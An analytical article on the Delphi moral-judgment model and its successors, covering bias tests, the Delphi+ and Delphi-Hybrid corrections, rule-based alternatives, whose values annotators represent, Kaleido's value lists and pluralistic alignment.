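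The builders tested Delphi for bias with 8,094 statements, made by combining 38 templates based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people. Most of Delphi's errors concerned people's wealth or where they come from.

| Category of group | Delphi | Delphi+ |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 1.30% (105 errors) | 0.68% (55) |
| Socioeconomic status | 6.07% (30) | 2.02% (10) |
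| Continent of origin | 2.96% (9) | 2.30% (7) |
| Country of origin | 1.81% (46) | 1.10% (28) |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.63% (5) | 0.13% (1) |
| Religion | 0.22% (1) | 0.44% (2) |
| Gender, sexual orientation | 0% | 0% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages the builders published. Delphi did worst on poor and homeless people and on people from places such as North Korea and the Middle East. It also judged that rich people should not have some rights. The builders suggest that people mostly mention privilege to criticize it, so a model may learn to associate the word "wealthy" with disapproval. Some errors may be misreadings, but the builders counted them as bias because they could not tell the two apart.

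The version of the test with "should" produced only 15 errors. The builders' explanation is that the word leads Delphi to judge by people's ideals. This is plausible because the wording without "should" is ambiguous. For example, the claim that North Koreans have the right to speak freely is true as a moral claim but false as a description of what their government allows.

A less flattering explanation is that "should" makes a model more likely to agree with anything. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) examines how such words influence language models' judgments of norms. The crudest version of this explanation, that a model agrees with every "should", probably fails here. Some templates describe a violation, such as a group being held in slavery, and the right response is to disagree. Such a model would have failed a template like that for all 213 groups, unless the builders also added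 "not".

Adding one word removed 90 of the 105 errors, considerably more than retraining later did. The measured bias therefore depends heavily on phrasing, and people who describe everyday situations to a model rarely phrase them as ideals. The test is also easy in that each statement names the right at stake. A model could agree that homeless people have a right to take part in public life and still approve of a library that turns them away.

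### Delphi+ and the choice of data

For Delphi+, the builders selected 78,131 queries that people had typed into the public demo. About 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 concerned race, and 30,000 concerned other identities such as religion or nationality. The rest were common queries of all kinds. At least three crowdworkers reviewed Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. This produced about 200,000 new judgments, which the builders added to Norm Bank before retraining the model. They kept conflicting answers to the same query to preserve the range of opinion.

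Errors on the human rights test fell from 105 to 55, and accuracy on Norm Bank stayed about the same. Most of the improvement came from socioeconomic groups (20 fewer errors) and countries (18 fewer). Delphi had made no errors on gender to begin with, so the queries about gender could not have improved that score. Errors on religion rose from one to two, which is too small a change to mean anything.

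Jiang and colleagues classified this method differently in the two papers. In a 2022 footnote, they thought their choice of queries approximated a top-down measure, but they called the method "still bottom-up" because crowdworkers supplied the judgments. In the journal article, they kept the explanation but changed the phrase to "still data driven", and presented Delphi+ as one of two hybrid approaches.

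The footnote was closer to the truth. A concern for equality determined which questions the crowdworkers saw, but it did not influence their answers. If most of them had thought it reasonable to fear black people walking towards them at night, Delphi+ would have learned that too. Showing them Delphi's answer first may also have made them more likely to accept it. A principle of equal rights, applied directly to the answers, would have overruled any that violated it, so the errors on this test would have been zero by definition.

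Choosing data still involves moral judgment, since the builders had to decide which gaps in Norm Bank mattered. Adding data can work well when the model's mistakes come from missing examples, and the fall in errors suggests that many of Delphi's did. But it can't correct a prejudice that the new crowdworkers share with the old ones, which is the problem the builders had turned to Rawls to address.

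### How Delphi-Hybrid reaches a verdict

Delphi-Hybrid does apply stated principles. The builders designed it for mistakes that people rarely make, such as Delphi's approval of genocide that creates jobs. It leaves Delphi itself unchanged and surrounds it with other programs, which work through an event like "shooting a bear to save your child" as follows:

1. A parser splits the event into its parts, here "shooting a bear" and "save your child". GPT-3 writes paraphrases, such as "defending your child by shooting a bear", and filters remove those that change the meaning.
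2. COMET, a language model trained on 1.33 million pieces of commonsense knowledge, infers what the event probably involves. For killing a bear, it infers among other things that the person wanted protection, needed a gun and seems brave.
3. A program counts the morally loaded terms in these inferences, and a set of symbolic rules turns the counts into verdicts.
4. Delphi gives its own verdicts on the whole event, the paraphrases and the parts.
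5. The program links every pair of verdicts that conflict logically, for instance when Delphi rates an event neutral and a paraphrase of it negative. The builders call the result a moral constraint graph.
6. An optimizer decides which verdicts to keep, and the majority of those gives the final answer.

The rules come from Bernard Gert, an American philosopher who tried to describe the moral system most thoughtful people already use without stating it. His ten rules include bans on killing, causing pain, disabling and deceiving. In the builders' version, one rule returns "neutral" if the inferences support protecting life more strongly than killing, because saving lives may justify the killing.

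The exception is sensible, but the program applies it by counting words. Someone who described a murder in terms of the lives it would protect might well get the exception too. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) warns that symbolic rules placed over a language model may produce "irresolvable conflicts or superficial compliance". Delphi-Hybrid's optimizer settles every conflict, but its compliance could still be superficial.

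The optimizer solves a problem known as MAX-SAT, short for maximum satisfiability. Given a set of weighted conditions that cannot all hold together, it looks for the choice that satisfies the greatest total weight. Let xᵢ be 1 if the system keeps verdict i and 0 if it drops it, and let wᵢ be the weight of that verdict. For each conflicting pair, xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if the system drops at least one of the two. The objective is to maximize

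Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ.

The first sum rewards keeping verdicts and the second rewards avoiding conflicts. Since the total available is fixed, maximizing the two sums together is the same as minimizing the weights of the dropped verdicts plus one for each remaining conflict.

### Genocide for the greater good

The builders illustrate the system with the phrase "mass genocide for greater good", which Delphi rates neutral. A smaller version of their example, with four verdicts and invented weights, shows how the optimizer handles that rating.

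| Verdict | Result | Illustrative weight |
|---|---|---|
| A. Delphi on the whole phrase | Neutral | 2 |
| B. Delphi on "mass genocide in the name of the greater good" | Negative | 2 |
| C. Delphi on "mass genocide" | Negative | 1 |
| D. The rule against killing | Negative | 1 |

Verdict A conflicts with each of the others, so there are three conflicts, and no choice could score more than 6 + 3 = 9.

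| Choice | Weight kept | Conflicts avoided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all four | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Keep A and B | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Keep only A | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Drop only A | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Dropping A is best because it violates a weight of 2, whereas keeping all four verdicts would violate 3. The remaining verdicts are all negative, so the final answer is negative.

In the builders' graph for this phrase, Delphi rates two paraphrases and "mass genocide" negative, and "achieve a greater good" positive. The symbolic rules add six negative verdicts, two each for killing, impartiality and the overall moral tone of the event. The final answer is negative there too, but it would have been negative without the rules, because three of Delphi's own five verdicts were negative. Asking Delphi the same question in several ways and taking the majority would have been enough. The example shows clearly how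 paraphrasing can correct an unstable model, but it does little to show that moral principles are needed.

The real weights also favor Delphi over the rules. The builders gave a weight of 3 to Delphi's verdict on the event and on each paraphrase, and a weight of 1 to each rule's verdict and each verdict on a part of the event. Dropping a verdict of weight 3 raises the total only if it conflicts with at least four of the verdicts that remain. If a single rule conflicts with Delphi's verdicts on an event and two paraphrases, the optimizer drops the rule. A rule can override Delphi's verdicts only if other verdicts support it or the builders have written it into the graph several times, as they did with the rule against killing.

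MAX-SAT also allows hard constraints, which no solution may break. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) uses them to limit what an agent can decide, and adds each norm as a weighted soft constraint. Delphi-Hybrid has only soft constraints, so enough contrary verdicts can override any of its rules. That suits a rule against killing, which needs exceptions for bears and mosquitoes, but a rule against genocide would be a better candidate for a hard constraint.

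### What the correction achieved

To test Delphi-Hybrid, the builders collected morally charged queries from the public demo that were difficult for Delphi. Five crowdworkers judged each query, and the majority judgment counted as the correct answer. Delphi-Hybrid's accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on these adversarial cases but 2.0% lower on a sample of Norm Bank.

Jiang and colleagues call the gain relatively sizeable and the loss minimal, although the loss is more than half as large as the gain. If both figures are percentage points, the hybrid makes fewer mistakes overall only if adversarial cases are at least 35% of what people ask. But approving of genocide is much worse than misjudging someone's table manners, so the trade may be worth making for a system that strangers will try to trick, even if it makes more mistakes overall. The 3.7% compares the whole system with plain Delphi,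 so it does not separate the effect of the rules from that of the paraphrases.

A larger problem with using the test as evidence that principles can correct prejudice is that its right answers are again the majority's answers. If a rule led Delphi-Hybrid to reject a prejudice that most crowdworkers shared, the test would count its answer as wrong. The results can therefore show that the system corrects Delphi where it departs from common opinion, but not where common opinion is itself prejudiced. The human rights test would have been more suitable, but the journal article reports results on it only for Delphi and Delphi+.

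The builders also describe the optimization as a way to make the model more consistent, which Delphi needed. Consistency does not guarantee better judgment, as De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They used a very different method, training a small Google model to argue about moral dilemmas and rewarding the arguments that the model itself rated best. Training reduced the share of ambiguous cases in which the model changed its verdict when they reversed the order of the options, from 14.3% to 6.6%. But it still sided with whoever told the story about as often (44.0%, compared with 45.3% before), and its accuracy in identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Delphi-Hybrid could fail in a similar way, since its optimizer would favor a consistent set of prejudiced verdicts over a mix of prejudiced and fair ones.

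A clearer advantage of Delphi-Hybrid is that people can inspect part of how it reaches a verdict. Someone who disagrees can look at the graph, see which judgments conflicted and change a rule or a weight, which isn't possible with plain Delphi. But the graph does not show why Delphi made any particular judgment, so the hybrid still relies mostly on judgments that nobody can trace further.

### Who chose the rules and the weights

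The builders chose Gert's theory, the keywords that trigger each rule, and the number of times each rule appears in the graph. They write that they were not endorsing Gert's theory and that other sets of rules would work too. That is fair for a demonstration, but anyone who puts such a system to use has to choose its rules. This is the kind of moral choice the builders had wanted researchers to avoid when they argued for learning from many people's judgments.

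The builders' choices do limit how much of their own morality they impose. Gert meant his rules to describe common morality, so they are closer to a summary of what people already think than to a proposal for reform. The builders also set the weights by what worked best on development data. If crowdworkers labeled those data, as they did the test cases, then each principle gets the weight that best helps the system agree with crowdworkers. This fits the aim of not imposing values, but it removes much of the reason for having principles, which was to overrule crowdworkers when they are prejudiced.

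The builders cannot fully satisfy both aims. A principle that corrects a majority needs authority from something other than the majority's agreement, and someone must decide which principles have it. A landlord who turns away a Roma family does not kill, disable or deceive anyone, so several of Gert's rules would not apply, and the judgment would depend on how the builders had programmed impartiality. The Universal Declaration would have been a more natural source of rules against discrimination. It has the backing of a public political process, and the builders had already turned it into templates, but they used it only to measure errors.

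Delphi-Hybrid also lacks the part of reflective equilibrium in which cases change principles. The optimizer may drop a rule's verdict to make the verdicts on one event fit together, but the rule, its weight and Delphi's parameters stay the same for the next event. Someone following Rawls would treat repeated conflicts as a reason to rewrite the rule or reconsider the judgments. The builders could start fairly easily by using the graphs to count how often the optimizer drops each rule, then examining the worst cases by hand.

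### Olson's alternative

Olson would give principles a much stronger position. The test of reversed verdicts requires a system to keep rejecting harm even after training on data that permit it, which implies that no amount of data should be able to overturn a basic moral principle. Olson rejects training a model on carefully chosen ethical data before release as a solution, because later data could still override what the model had learned. The same objection applies to Delphi+, whose improvement comes entirely from additional data.

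Olson proposes that a system learn from experience what actions involve and what they cause, but take its basic moral evaluations from axioms. To decide whether a child may hit a brother with a bat, it would use the learned fact that bats injure people and the axiom that harming people is wrong. Olson calls the task of connecting learned norms to axioms the "norm grounding problem". Conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, don't follow from an axiom, so a system should learn them from others. Norm Bank contains both kinds of norms, and Delphi has no way to distinguish them.

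Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, built a system of this kind by adding moral prohibitions and rules of deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission) to a program that learns norms. They tested it with a questionnaire adapted from research on moral development. After adversarial training, the program still judged moral situations correctly and could still learn conventions. This is better evidence for principles as a safeguard than anything in the Delphi papers, because it tests the principles against data that conflict with them. The test does not show that the axioms were the right ones or that they would be enough for the range of situations people typed into Delphi.

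Olson has since become more critical of fixed axioms. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) points out that a rule against harm would forbid a surgeon to cut into a willing patient unless somebody had added an exception, and nobody can list all the exceptions in advance. Such rules also ignore a person's purpose, and a system that has only the rules cannot criticize them. A hybrid can handle exceptions better than axioms alone because Delphi was trained on a great many ordinary cases, and its verdicts on surgery could outweigh a rule against causing pain.

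Olson's own solution is to replace the list of axioms with a procedure from Immanuel Kant. Suppose Karli wants money to travel and considers getting it from her friend Jan by falsely promising to pay it back. The procedure takes her action and purpose together and generalizes them into a law:

for every agent a who wills to have travel money, there is some agent b to whom a makes a false promise.

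It then checks whether the action would still achieve its purpose in a world where everyone followed that law. It would not, because nobody would believe such promises, so Karli is not allowed to make one. Olson expresses this in a formal logic and works through three cases from Kantian ethics. The system needs no built-in rule against lying, but it needs enough factual knowledge to predict what would happen if everyone lied.

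This means programmers have to write in fewer moral judgments, but they still influence the result. Kant's principle is a controversial choice, and philosophers disagree about how to interpret it. The verdict can also depend on how one describes the action. Olson leaves an action's circumstances out of the formalism for now because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want.

### Principles that cases can revise

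Newer systems come closer to the two-way adjustment that Delphi-Hybrid lacks. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adds an ethics module to an agent that learns by trial and reward. The module's default rules derive obligations from the morally relevant facts, and rules with higher priority can override those with lower priority. Delphi-Hybrid adds up weights, but this module ranks its rules explicitly, so a person can read which obligation prevailed and why.

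Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to language models in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*. (Their co-author Patrick Schramowski led the study of BERT's moral associations.) They cite Delphi's biases as evidence that learning from examples is not enough, and Delphi-Hybrid as evidence that combining learning with principles is feasible. In their design, GRACE, a moral module works out which kinds of action are permissible, an ordinary AI agent chooses among them, and a guard blocks anything else. A "moral advisor", who may be a person or a committee, reviews the results and gives reasons for any correction.

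Their example is a therapy assistant that starts with two rules, to protect private data and to follow the patient's stated wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The assistant keeps the patient's location private and does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. Because of this one case, the moral module adds a rule requiring such reports and ranks it above privacy for every later patient.

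In GRACE, however, the adjustment still runs mainly in one direction, because the advisor's judgments can revise the principles but the principles can never overrule the advisor, even a prejudiced one. The design is also mostly untested. Two small implementations exist, but Jahn and colleagues have yet to measure how reliably the full system follows its rules or how well it takes advice from real people.

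The therapy example also shows a limit of stated rules. If the patient adds, "please do not intervene", the new rule about harm conflicts with the rule about following the patient's wishes, and nobody has ranked the two. GRACE then treats both courses as permissible. Until the advisor supplies a ranking, the underlying agent, a language model, decides whether to call for help using whatever moral judgment it acquired in training.

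## Whose judgments the model learned, and the turn to many values

A model learns its moral judgments from particular people, and critics charged that Delphi had learned from a narrow group, mostly white Americans. Talat and colleagues also doubted that any crowdsourced dataset could be diverse enough for the purpose.

The builders' description of whose judgments Delphi learned changed a good deal between 2021 and 2025. In 2021 they advertised Norm Bank as a collection of "diverse moral acceptability judgments", but warned in the same paper that it mainly reflected the English-speaking cultures of the United States. Near the start of the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues describe the judgments as coming "primarily from educated, white crowdworkers in the US". They call this a limited slice of the population and ask other researchers to collect data from the rest of the world.

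Nobody has a full account of who the annotators were. The builders had no access to them and could only repeat what the makers of each dataset had published. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) reports that for ETHICS and Scruples, this was little more than that the annotators worked through Mechanical Turk. The other datasets' annotators resembled American Mechanical Turk workers in general, who are younger, better educated, poorer and more often white than the US population. These workers also lean Democratic, though none of the datasets recorded their annotators' politics.

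Even less is known about the people who rated Delphi's answers for the 92.8% result, because the builders did not collect their demographics. The raters also worked through Mechanical Turk, so the score probably measures how well Delphi satisfies people much like those who supplied its data.

### Errors about other cultures

Delphi's judgments reflect some foreign customs. The model labels greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam. But it labels eating with your left hand "normal" in India and Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean and offensive.

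Jiang and colleagues count Delphi's answer about the left hand as an error, which fits awkwardly with their description of Delphi as a predictor of US participants' judgments. Many Americans would presumably give the same answer, so it may be a correct prediction of their views. It is wrong only if Delphi is supposed to predict what Indians think, and Norm Bank contains little from which it could have learned that.

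Three of Delphi's builders helped measure the problem more systematically. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) asked 612 volunteers from around the world to judge 300 situations from Social Chemistry, the dataset that supplies most of Norm Bank. For each group of volunteers, they averaged the answers to each situation and correlated these averages with Delphi's output.

| Volunteers | Answers given | Social Chemistry | Delphi | GPT-4 |
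|---|---|---|---|---|
| From English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| From Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| From Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Native English speakers | 7,338 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Other native languages | 2,157 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that the dataset and both models fit educated, white, young people from English-speaking countries best. Delphi shows this pattern less strongly than Social Chemistry, mostly because it agrees less with the English-speaking volunteers rather than more with others.

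The differences between countries are also less certain than they look. Volunteers from English-speaking countries gave about 28 answers per situation, while those from Latin America gave fewer than one. Averaging 28 answers removes much of the noise found in a single answer, and noise lowers a correlation. Given how much the English-speaking volunteers disagreed with one another, a sample as small as the Latin American one would have cut their correlation with Delphi from 0.61 to between 0.4 and 0.5, which would account for most of the gap between the two groups. The Baltic figure is based on even fewer answers. The lower figure for non-native speakers is better evidence of a real difference, since they gave about seven answers per situation.

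### Delphi's answers to morality questionnaires

Fraser and colleagues, at the National Research Council Canada, gave Delphi three questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral outlook, and compared the results with published findings about different groups. Since Delphi could not answer on a seven-point scale, they rewrote each statement as a set of sentences for it to accept or reject, and counted how often it did each.

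| Questionnaire | What it compares | Delphi's result |
|---|---|---|
| Community, Autonomy and Divinity Scale | Personal rights, duties to the group, and religious purity | Autonomy highest, then divinity, then community |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity | Care and fairness highest, loyalty lowest |
| Oxford Utilitarianism Scale | Equal concern for everyone, and harming some people for the greater good | Full agreement with equal concern, none with harming people |

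Young Americans tend to put autonomy first, American liberals give most weight to care and fairness, and Democrats are more likely than Republicans to endorse equal concern for everyone. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's morality resembles that of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, the kinds of people who provided most of the annotations.

The overall match is plausible, but the rankings depend heavily on wording. Delphi agreed with every statement in the second part of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, so the researchers compared the five foundations by how reliably it rejected mild opposites of those statements, such as "Sometimes I am not proud of my country's history". A model that handles "sometimes" badly could get a strange loyalty score for that reason alone. On the first questionnaire, Delphi scored 10 out of 10 for the idea that following scripture can never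 be wrong, but 3.5 for the same idea about religious tradition.

Some of Delphi's other answers did not fit the profile. People who put autonomy first usually see nothing immoral in an act that harms nobody, even a disgusting one. Delphi condemned all five such acts, including a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. It also disapproved of 11 of 16 harmless but odd acts, such as putting ketchup on a Caesar salad, which few young liberals would call wrong.

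### The evidence for shared norms

The builders' counterweight to all this is that people's moral systems have a lot in common. In the journal article they cite work from several fields:

- in law, a comparison of criminal codes that asks whether every society prohibits homicide;
- in anthropology, a study of whether people in 60 societies consider cooperation good;
- in psychology, a survey of 70,000 people in 42 countries about moral dilemmas, and experiments on children's sense of fairness in seven societies;
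- in philosophy, Bernard Gert's account of common morality, which also supplied the rules for Delphi-Hybrid.

Their hope of teaching AI "moral universals" rests on this evidence.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks moral disagreement makes the project hopeless, but a weaker reply to the charge about Delphi's annotators, because the shared norms are mostly very general. In the fairness experiments, for instance, children in all seven societies came to reject getting less than another child, but in only three did they also come to reject getting more. Norm Bank is mostly about everyday conduct, such as how to eat and when to make noise, where customs vary much more than they do on murder. A narrow group of annotators may therefore distort a model's judgments about table manners far more than its judgments about homicide.

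### A kind lie and a blue shirt

More diverse annotators would not have solved a second problem, which is that a single verdict hides disagreement. In the joint talk of December 2023, Jiang and Talat each presented their own work, and Jiang illustrated the problem with two situations. One person thinks that lying to protect a friend's feelings is bad because one should always be honest. Another thinks that it is good because it helps the friend. Both think that wearing a blue shirt doesn't matter. If bad counts as −1, neutral as 0 and good as +1, the averages are

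(−1 + 1) / 2 = 0 for the lie, and (0 + 0) / 2 = 0 for the shirt.

Both come out as "neutral", although people care about the lie and disagree about it, while nobody cares about the shirt.

Delphi's training favors the most common answer over the average, but this loses the same information. Fraser and colleagues note, for example, that an early version of the demo answered "It's murder" to "Aborting a baby", which caused outrage, and that a later version answered "It's acceptable". In a 2021 Pew poll, 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it to be illegal in all or most. The poll was about law rather than morality, but it suggests that either answer misrepresents a great many people. Fraser and colleagues add that a majority verdict may disproportionately leave out the views of groups that already suffer discrimination.

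Reporting the split would be enough to distinguish the lie from the shirt, but it would not show why people disagree or that one person may feel pulled both ways. To show this, Jiang turned to value pluralism, the view that several valid values can conflict in a case and cannot be reduced to a single scale. For example, a value pluralist can think that honesty and kindness both matter and that no formula converts one into the other. Relativism, by contrast, holds that no moral system is more correct than another.

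### Listing values instead of giving a verdict

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tried to build a system based on this view. Seven of the paper's 13 authors also worked on Delphi. The system, called Kaleido, lists the values, rights and duties that bear on a situation and predicts whether each one supports or opposes the action, instead of judging the situation itself.

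The training data, ValuePrism, started from 1.3 million queries people had typed into the Delphi demo. The researchers filtered these to 31,000 situations and asked GPT-4 to list the relevant considerations for each, explain them, and label whether they counted for or against the action. For driving 50 mph over the speed limit to get one's wife to a hospital, GPT-4 listed her well-being and the duty to protect one's family in favor, and safety and the duty to obey the law against. It produced about 98,000 values, 49,000 rights and 72,000 duties, for $1,043.80. Sorensen and colleagues chose GPT-4 because crowdworkers would have cost too much, and because they found that it often produced a wider range of considerations than they did themselves.

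They then trained Kaleido, a much smaller model with 3 billion parameters in its standard version, to imitate GPT-4's lists. For a new situation, such as biking to work instead of driving, it works as follows:

1. It generates 100 candidate values, rights and duties.
2. It scores each one for relevance, meaning the probability that the item belongs with this situation. Health and fitness scores 0.97, and non-discrimination scores 0.04. The system drops items with low scores.
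3. It goes through the rest from most to least relevant and drops any that is too similar to one it has already kept. "Contribute to a cleaner environment" goes because it nearly repeats "be environmentally responsible".
4. For each remaining item, it estimates the probabilities that the item supports the action, opposes it or could do either.

Kaleido's relevance score mainly predicts whether GPT-4 would have listed an item for a situation, because Kaleido learned it by distinguishing GPT-4's items for a situation from items for other situations. When the researchers asked 18 people about each of 700 items, the score's correlation with the share who found an item relevant was only about 0.3.

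### How people rated the lists

Three crowdworkers checked each item in a tenth of ValuePrism. All three rated the item good in 91% of cases and accepted its direction in 87%. They suggested a missing consideration only 0.35% of the time. The approval rates are high, but the workers were asked whether an item was reasonable, and people can find a value reasonable without sharing it. They may also have overlooked omissions, since thinking of what a list has left out is much harder than approving what is there.

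Crowdworkers preferred Kaleido's lists to GPT-4's in 55.5% of comparisons, and the largest version's in 58.3%. Kaleido's lists were also longer, with about eight items to GPT-4's seven. When the researchers limited Kaleido to five items, the preference rate fell to 39%, so its advantage may come partly from length.

To find out whose values the data represented, Sorensen and colleagues recruited 613 people in the United States, deliberately trying to reach marginalized groups. Participants saw 683 items attached to 100 situations. They agreed with the items 81% of the time, and 30% of the time they reported that a perspective of their own was missing. The 30% figure is hard to interpret, because many people wrote only "Yes" or something that fit none of the three categories, such as "do what is correct", but it is still a reason not to rely on the 0.35%.

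The researchers found no significant differences between demographic groups in overall agreement after correcting for the number of tests. But this comparison has the same problem as the blue shirt example. If liberals reject some items and conservatives reject others, the two groups can have the same average and still disagree about a great deal. Individual items show signs of this. On sheltering a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851, 16 of 17 liberals but only 7 of 17 conservatives agreed that a duty to protect life applied. With so few people per item, a difference like this could sometimes arise by chance, and the study was too small to show how common such splits are.

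All 613 participants lived in the United States, and the data are entirely in English. In the joint talk, Jiang acknowledged that Kaleido probably fits the values of English-speaking countries better and can adopt GPT-4's biases. In this respect, Kaleido is arguably worse than Norm Bank. The crowdworkers behind Norm Bank were a narrow group, but researchers knew roughly who many of them were. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whose writing and ratings shaped which values GPT-4 identifies as relevant. In the study by Santy and colleagues, GPT-4's judgments also matched those of volunteers from English-speaking countries most closely.

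Sorensen and colleagues also worried about false balance, where a system invents a reason in favor of something indefensible. They tested Kaleido on ten plainly bad actions, including genocide, and it listed nothing in support of any of them. This is reassuring, but they did not add the kind of supposed benefit, such as creating jobs, that had led Delphi to misjudge bad actions.

### When a decision is still needed

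Kaleido can turn its list back into a verdict. If R(v|a) is the relevance of consideration v to action a, and V(v|a) is its direction, the verdict is

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a), taken over everything on the list.

With support as +1 and opposition as −1, a lie that pits honesty against a friend's well-being gets −1 + 1 = 0 if both are fully relevant. That is the same "neutral" as before. Kaleido avoids this by keeping the weights for support and opposition separate and measuring how evenly they are divided, using the entropy

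H = −Σ p log₂ p, taken over the possible directions.

The entropy H is 1 when support and opposition are evenly split, and 0 when all the weight is on "either", as with the shirt. Sorensen and colleagues tested this on 1,367 scenarios that other researchers had labeled clear or ambiguous, and entropy tended to be higher for the ambiguous ones. Kaleido can therefore signal that a question is contested, which Delphi's phrases could not do.

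Kaleido was much worse than Delphi at giving verdicts. It matched 48.2% of Social Chemistry's labels, barely more than the 46.7% from always choosing the most common label, whereas Delphi matched 78.0%. The gap is unsurprising because Delphi had trained on that dataset and Kaleido had not. Kaleido's advantage is that a user can see which considerations produced the verdict and set the weight of any of them to zero. But somebody has to choose the weights, and people who agree on all the considerations may still disagree about how much weight each should get.

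### The joint talk as a record of the dispute

The talk by Jiang and Talat shows how directly the dispute influenced this work. Jiang spent most of the time on Kaleido and criticized current AI methods for erasing variation, much as Talat and colleagues had criticized Delphi. Jiang also listed other projects that followed Delphi, including ClarifyDelphi, which generates a question about the context of a situation. This addresses the complaint that a line of text leaves out too much.

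By Talat's account, a friend mentioned Delphi at about three in the morning on 16 October 2021, and Talat posted a first reaction on Twitter within the hour. The co-authors began planning the critique a few days later and released a draft on 7 November. Talat considered dropping it whenever the online argument died down, and wanted to avoid being too harsh. The slides list "a lot of hurt feelings" among the outcomes. NLP News' *The Big Picture of AI Research*, written by one of the workshop's organizers, reports that both speakers considered conflict a normal part of science that should be handled with honesty and good faith.

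Talat and Jiang had resolved a personal conflict, and Jiang had taken up one of the criticisms, but this does not mean that Talat came to accept the project. The builders did not abandon verdicts. In the journal article, they still report how often Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels, and they present pluralism as future work.

### Pluralistic alignment since Kaleido

Researchers now call this line of work "pluralistic alignment". *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and others, 2024) describes three forms it could take. A model could present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular viewpoint on request, or give different answers in the same proportions as a population does. Kaleido is an attempt to present the range. Matching a population's proportions would be closest to an opinion survey, which is what Delphi's builders had compared their model to.

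Results from 2025 suggest that general-purpose models still had trouble with disagreement. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Giuseppe Russo and colleagues compared language models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas. The models matched people's judgments closely where most people agreed but much less closely where people were divided, and they appealed to a narrower range of values. *Artificial Hivemind*, a study Jiang led that year, found that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, and that automated judges of answer quality track people's ratings less well where people's preferences differ. Models do not seem to become pluralistic just by getting larger and better, which supports the builders' view that somebody has to work on pluralism deliberately.

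By dropping the verdict, the builders mostly conceded the critics' point about averaging. Talat and colleagues had argued that ethics develops through debate and dissent, and a list of conflicting considerations gives people something to debate, which a verdict like "it's okay" does not. A list also fits the future they preferred, in which models help people decide. The builders have also conceded the facts behind the charge that Delphi represents a narrow group, but they have not yet offered a remedy, because a list can contain many values and still come from one culture.

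The concession also weakens the builders' first defense, that machines need a moral sense because they already make decisions with moral weight. Fraser and colleagues ask what a machine should do when it learns that 70% of annotators think an action is right and 30% think it is wrong, and a list of values raises the same problem. A person can read Kaleido's list and then decide, but a self-driving car has to either brake or not, so its designers must still decide how much each consideration counts.

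## A research prototype, an adviser, or a part of other systems

A model that gives moral verdicts has three possible uses. Researchers can study it, people can ask it for advice, and other software can use it as a component. For example, a car's software could consult it before braking. Delphi's builders say they made it for research, not for advice, and they have also promoted it as a component.

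Most of the public ridicule was about Delphi's bad answers. A bad answer may mislead someone if Delphi is an adviser, but counts as a research finding if it is only a prototype. This defense works only if people use Delphi as intended, and the builders had some influence over that through how they presented the demo.

### The demo at launch and afterwards

Ask Delphi opened on the day the first paper appeared. The name recalls the Greek oracle that people consulted for advice. Journalists mostly took the demo for an adviser. The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021) described its output as "dubious moral advice", and Futurism ran the headline *Scientists Built an AI to Give Ethical Advice* (2021).

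AI2 then changed the demo several times:

- Within days it added a disclaimer, according to Carnegie Council. In the wording Futurism reported about a week after the launch, the demo was in its beta phase and nobody should use it "for advice, or to aid in social understanding of humans".
- Another early disclaimer explained that Delphi guesses what an average American might think of a situation.
- Visitors soon had to tick three boxes accepting terms and conditions before they could ask anything. Dazed's *An ethical AI trained on human morals has turned racist* reports that they had to confirm they understood Delphi was a work in progress with limitations.
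- The builders added filters to the output and updated the model, which had reached version 1.0.4 when Carnegie Council reviewed it. Version 1.0 had condemned violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children, and version 1.0.4 did not.

The disclaimer about the average American is relevant to the dispute over whether Delphi only describes opinion, because it specified whose opinion Delphi was supposed to predict. But the answer still read "it's wrong", and a screenshot of it on Twitter would usually have left out the disclaimer.

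Jiang told Futurism that Delphi "is not built to give people advice" and called it a research prototype for studying how AI systems could understand social norms. Jiang also said the current version was meant to highlight the wide gap between the moral reasoning of machines and humans. If so, the bad answers were useful, and filtering them partly defeated the purpose. The filters made sense as protection for visitors who might believe the answers or be hurt by them, but those visitors no longer saw the model described in the paper. The builders were studying Delphi in public while running a service for strangers, and those two aims called for different choices about filtering.

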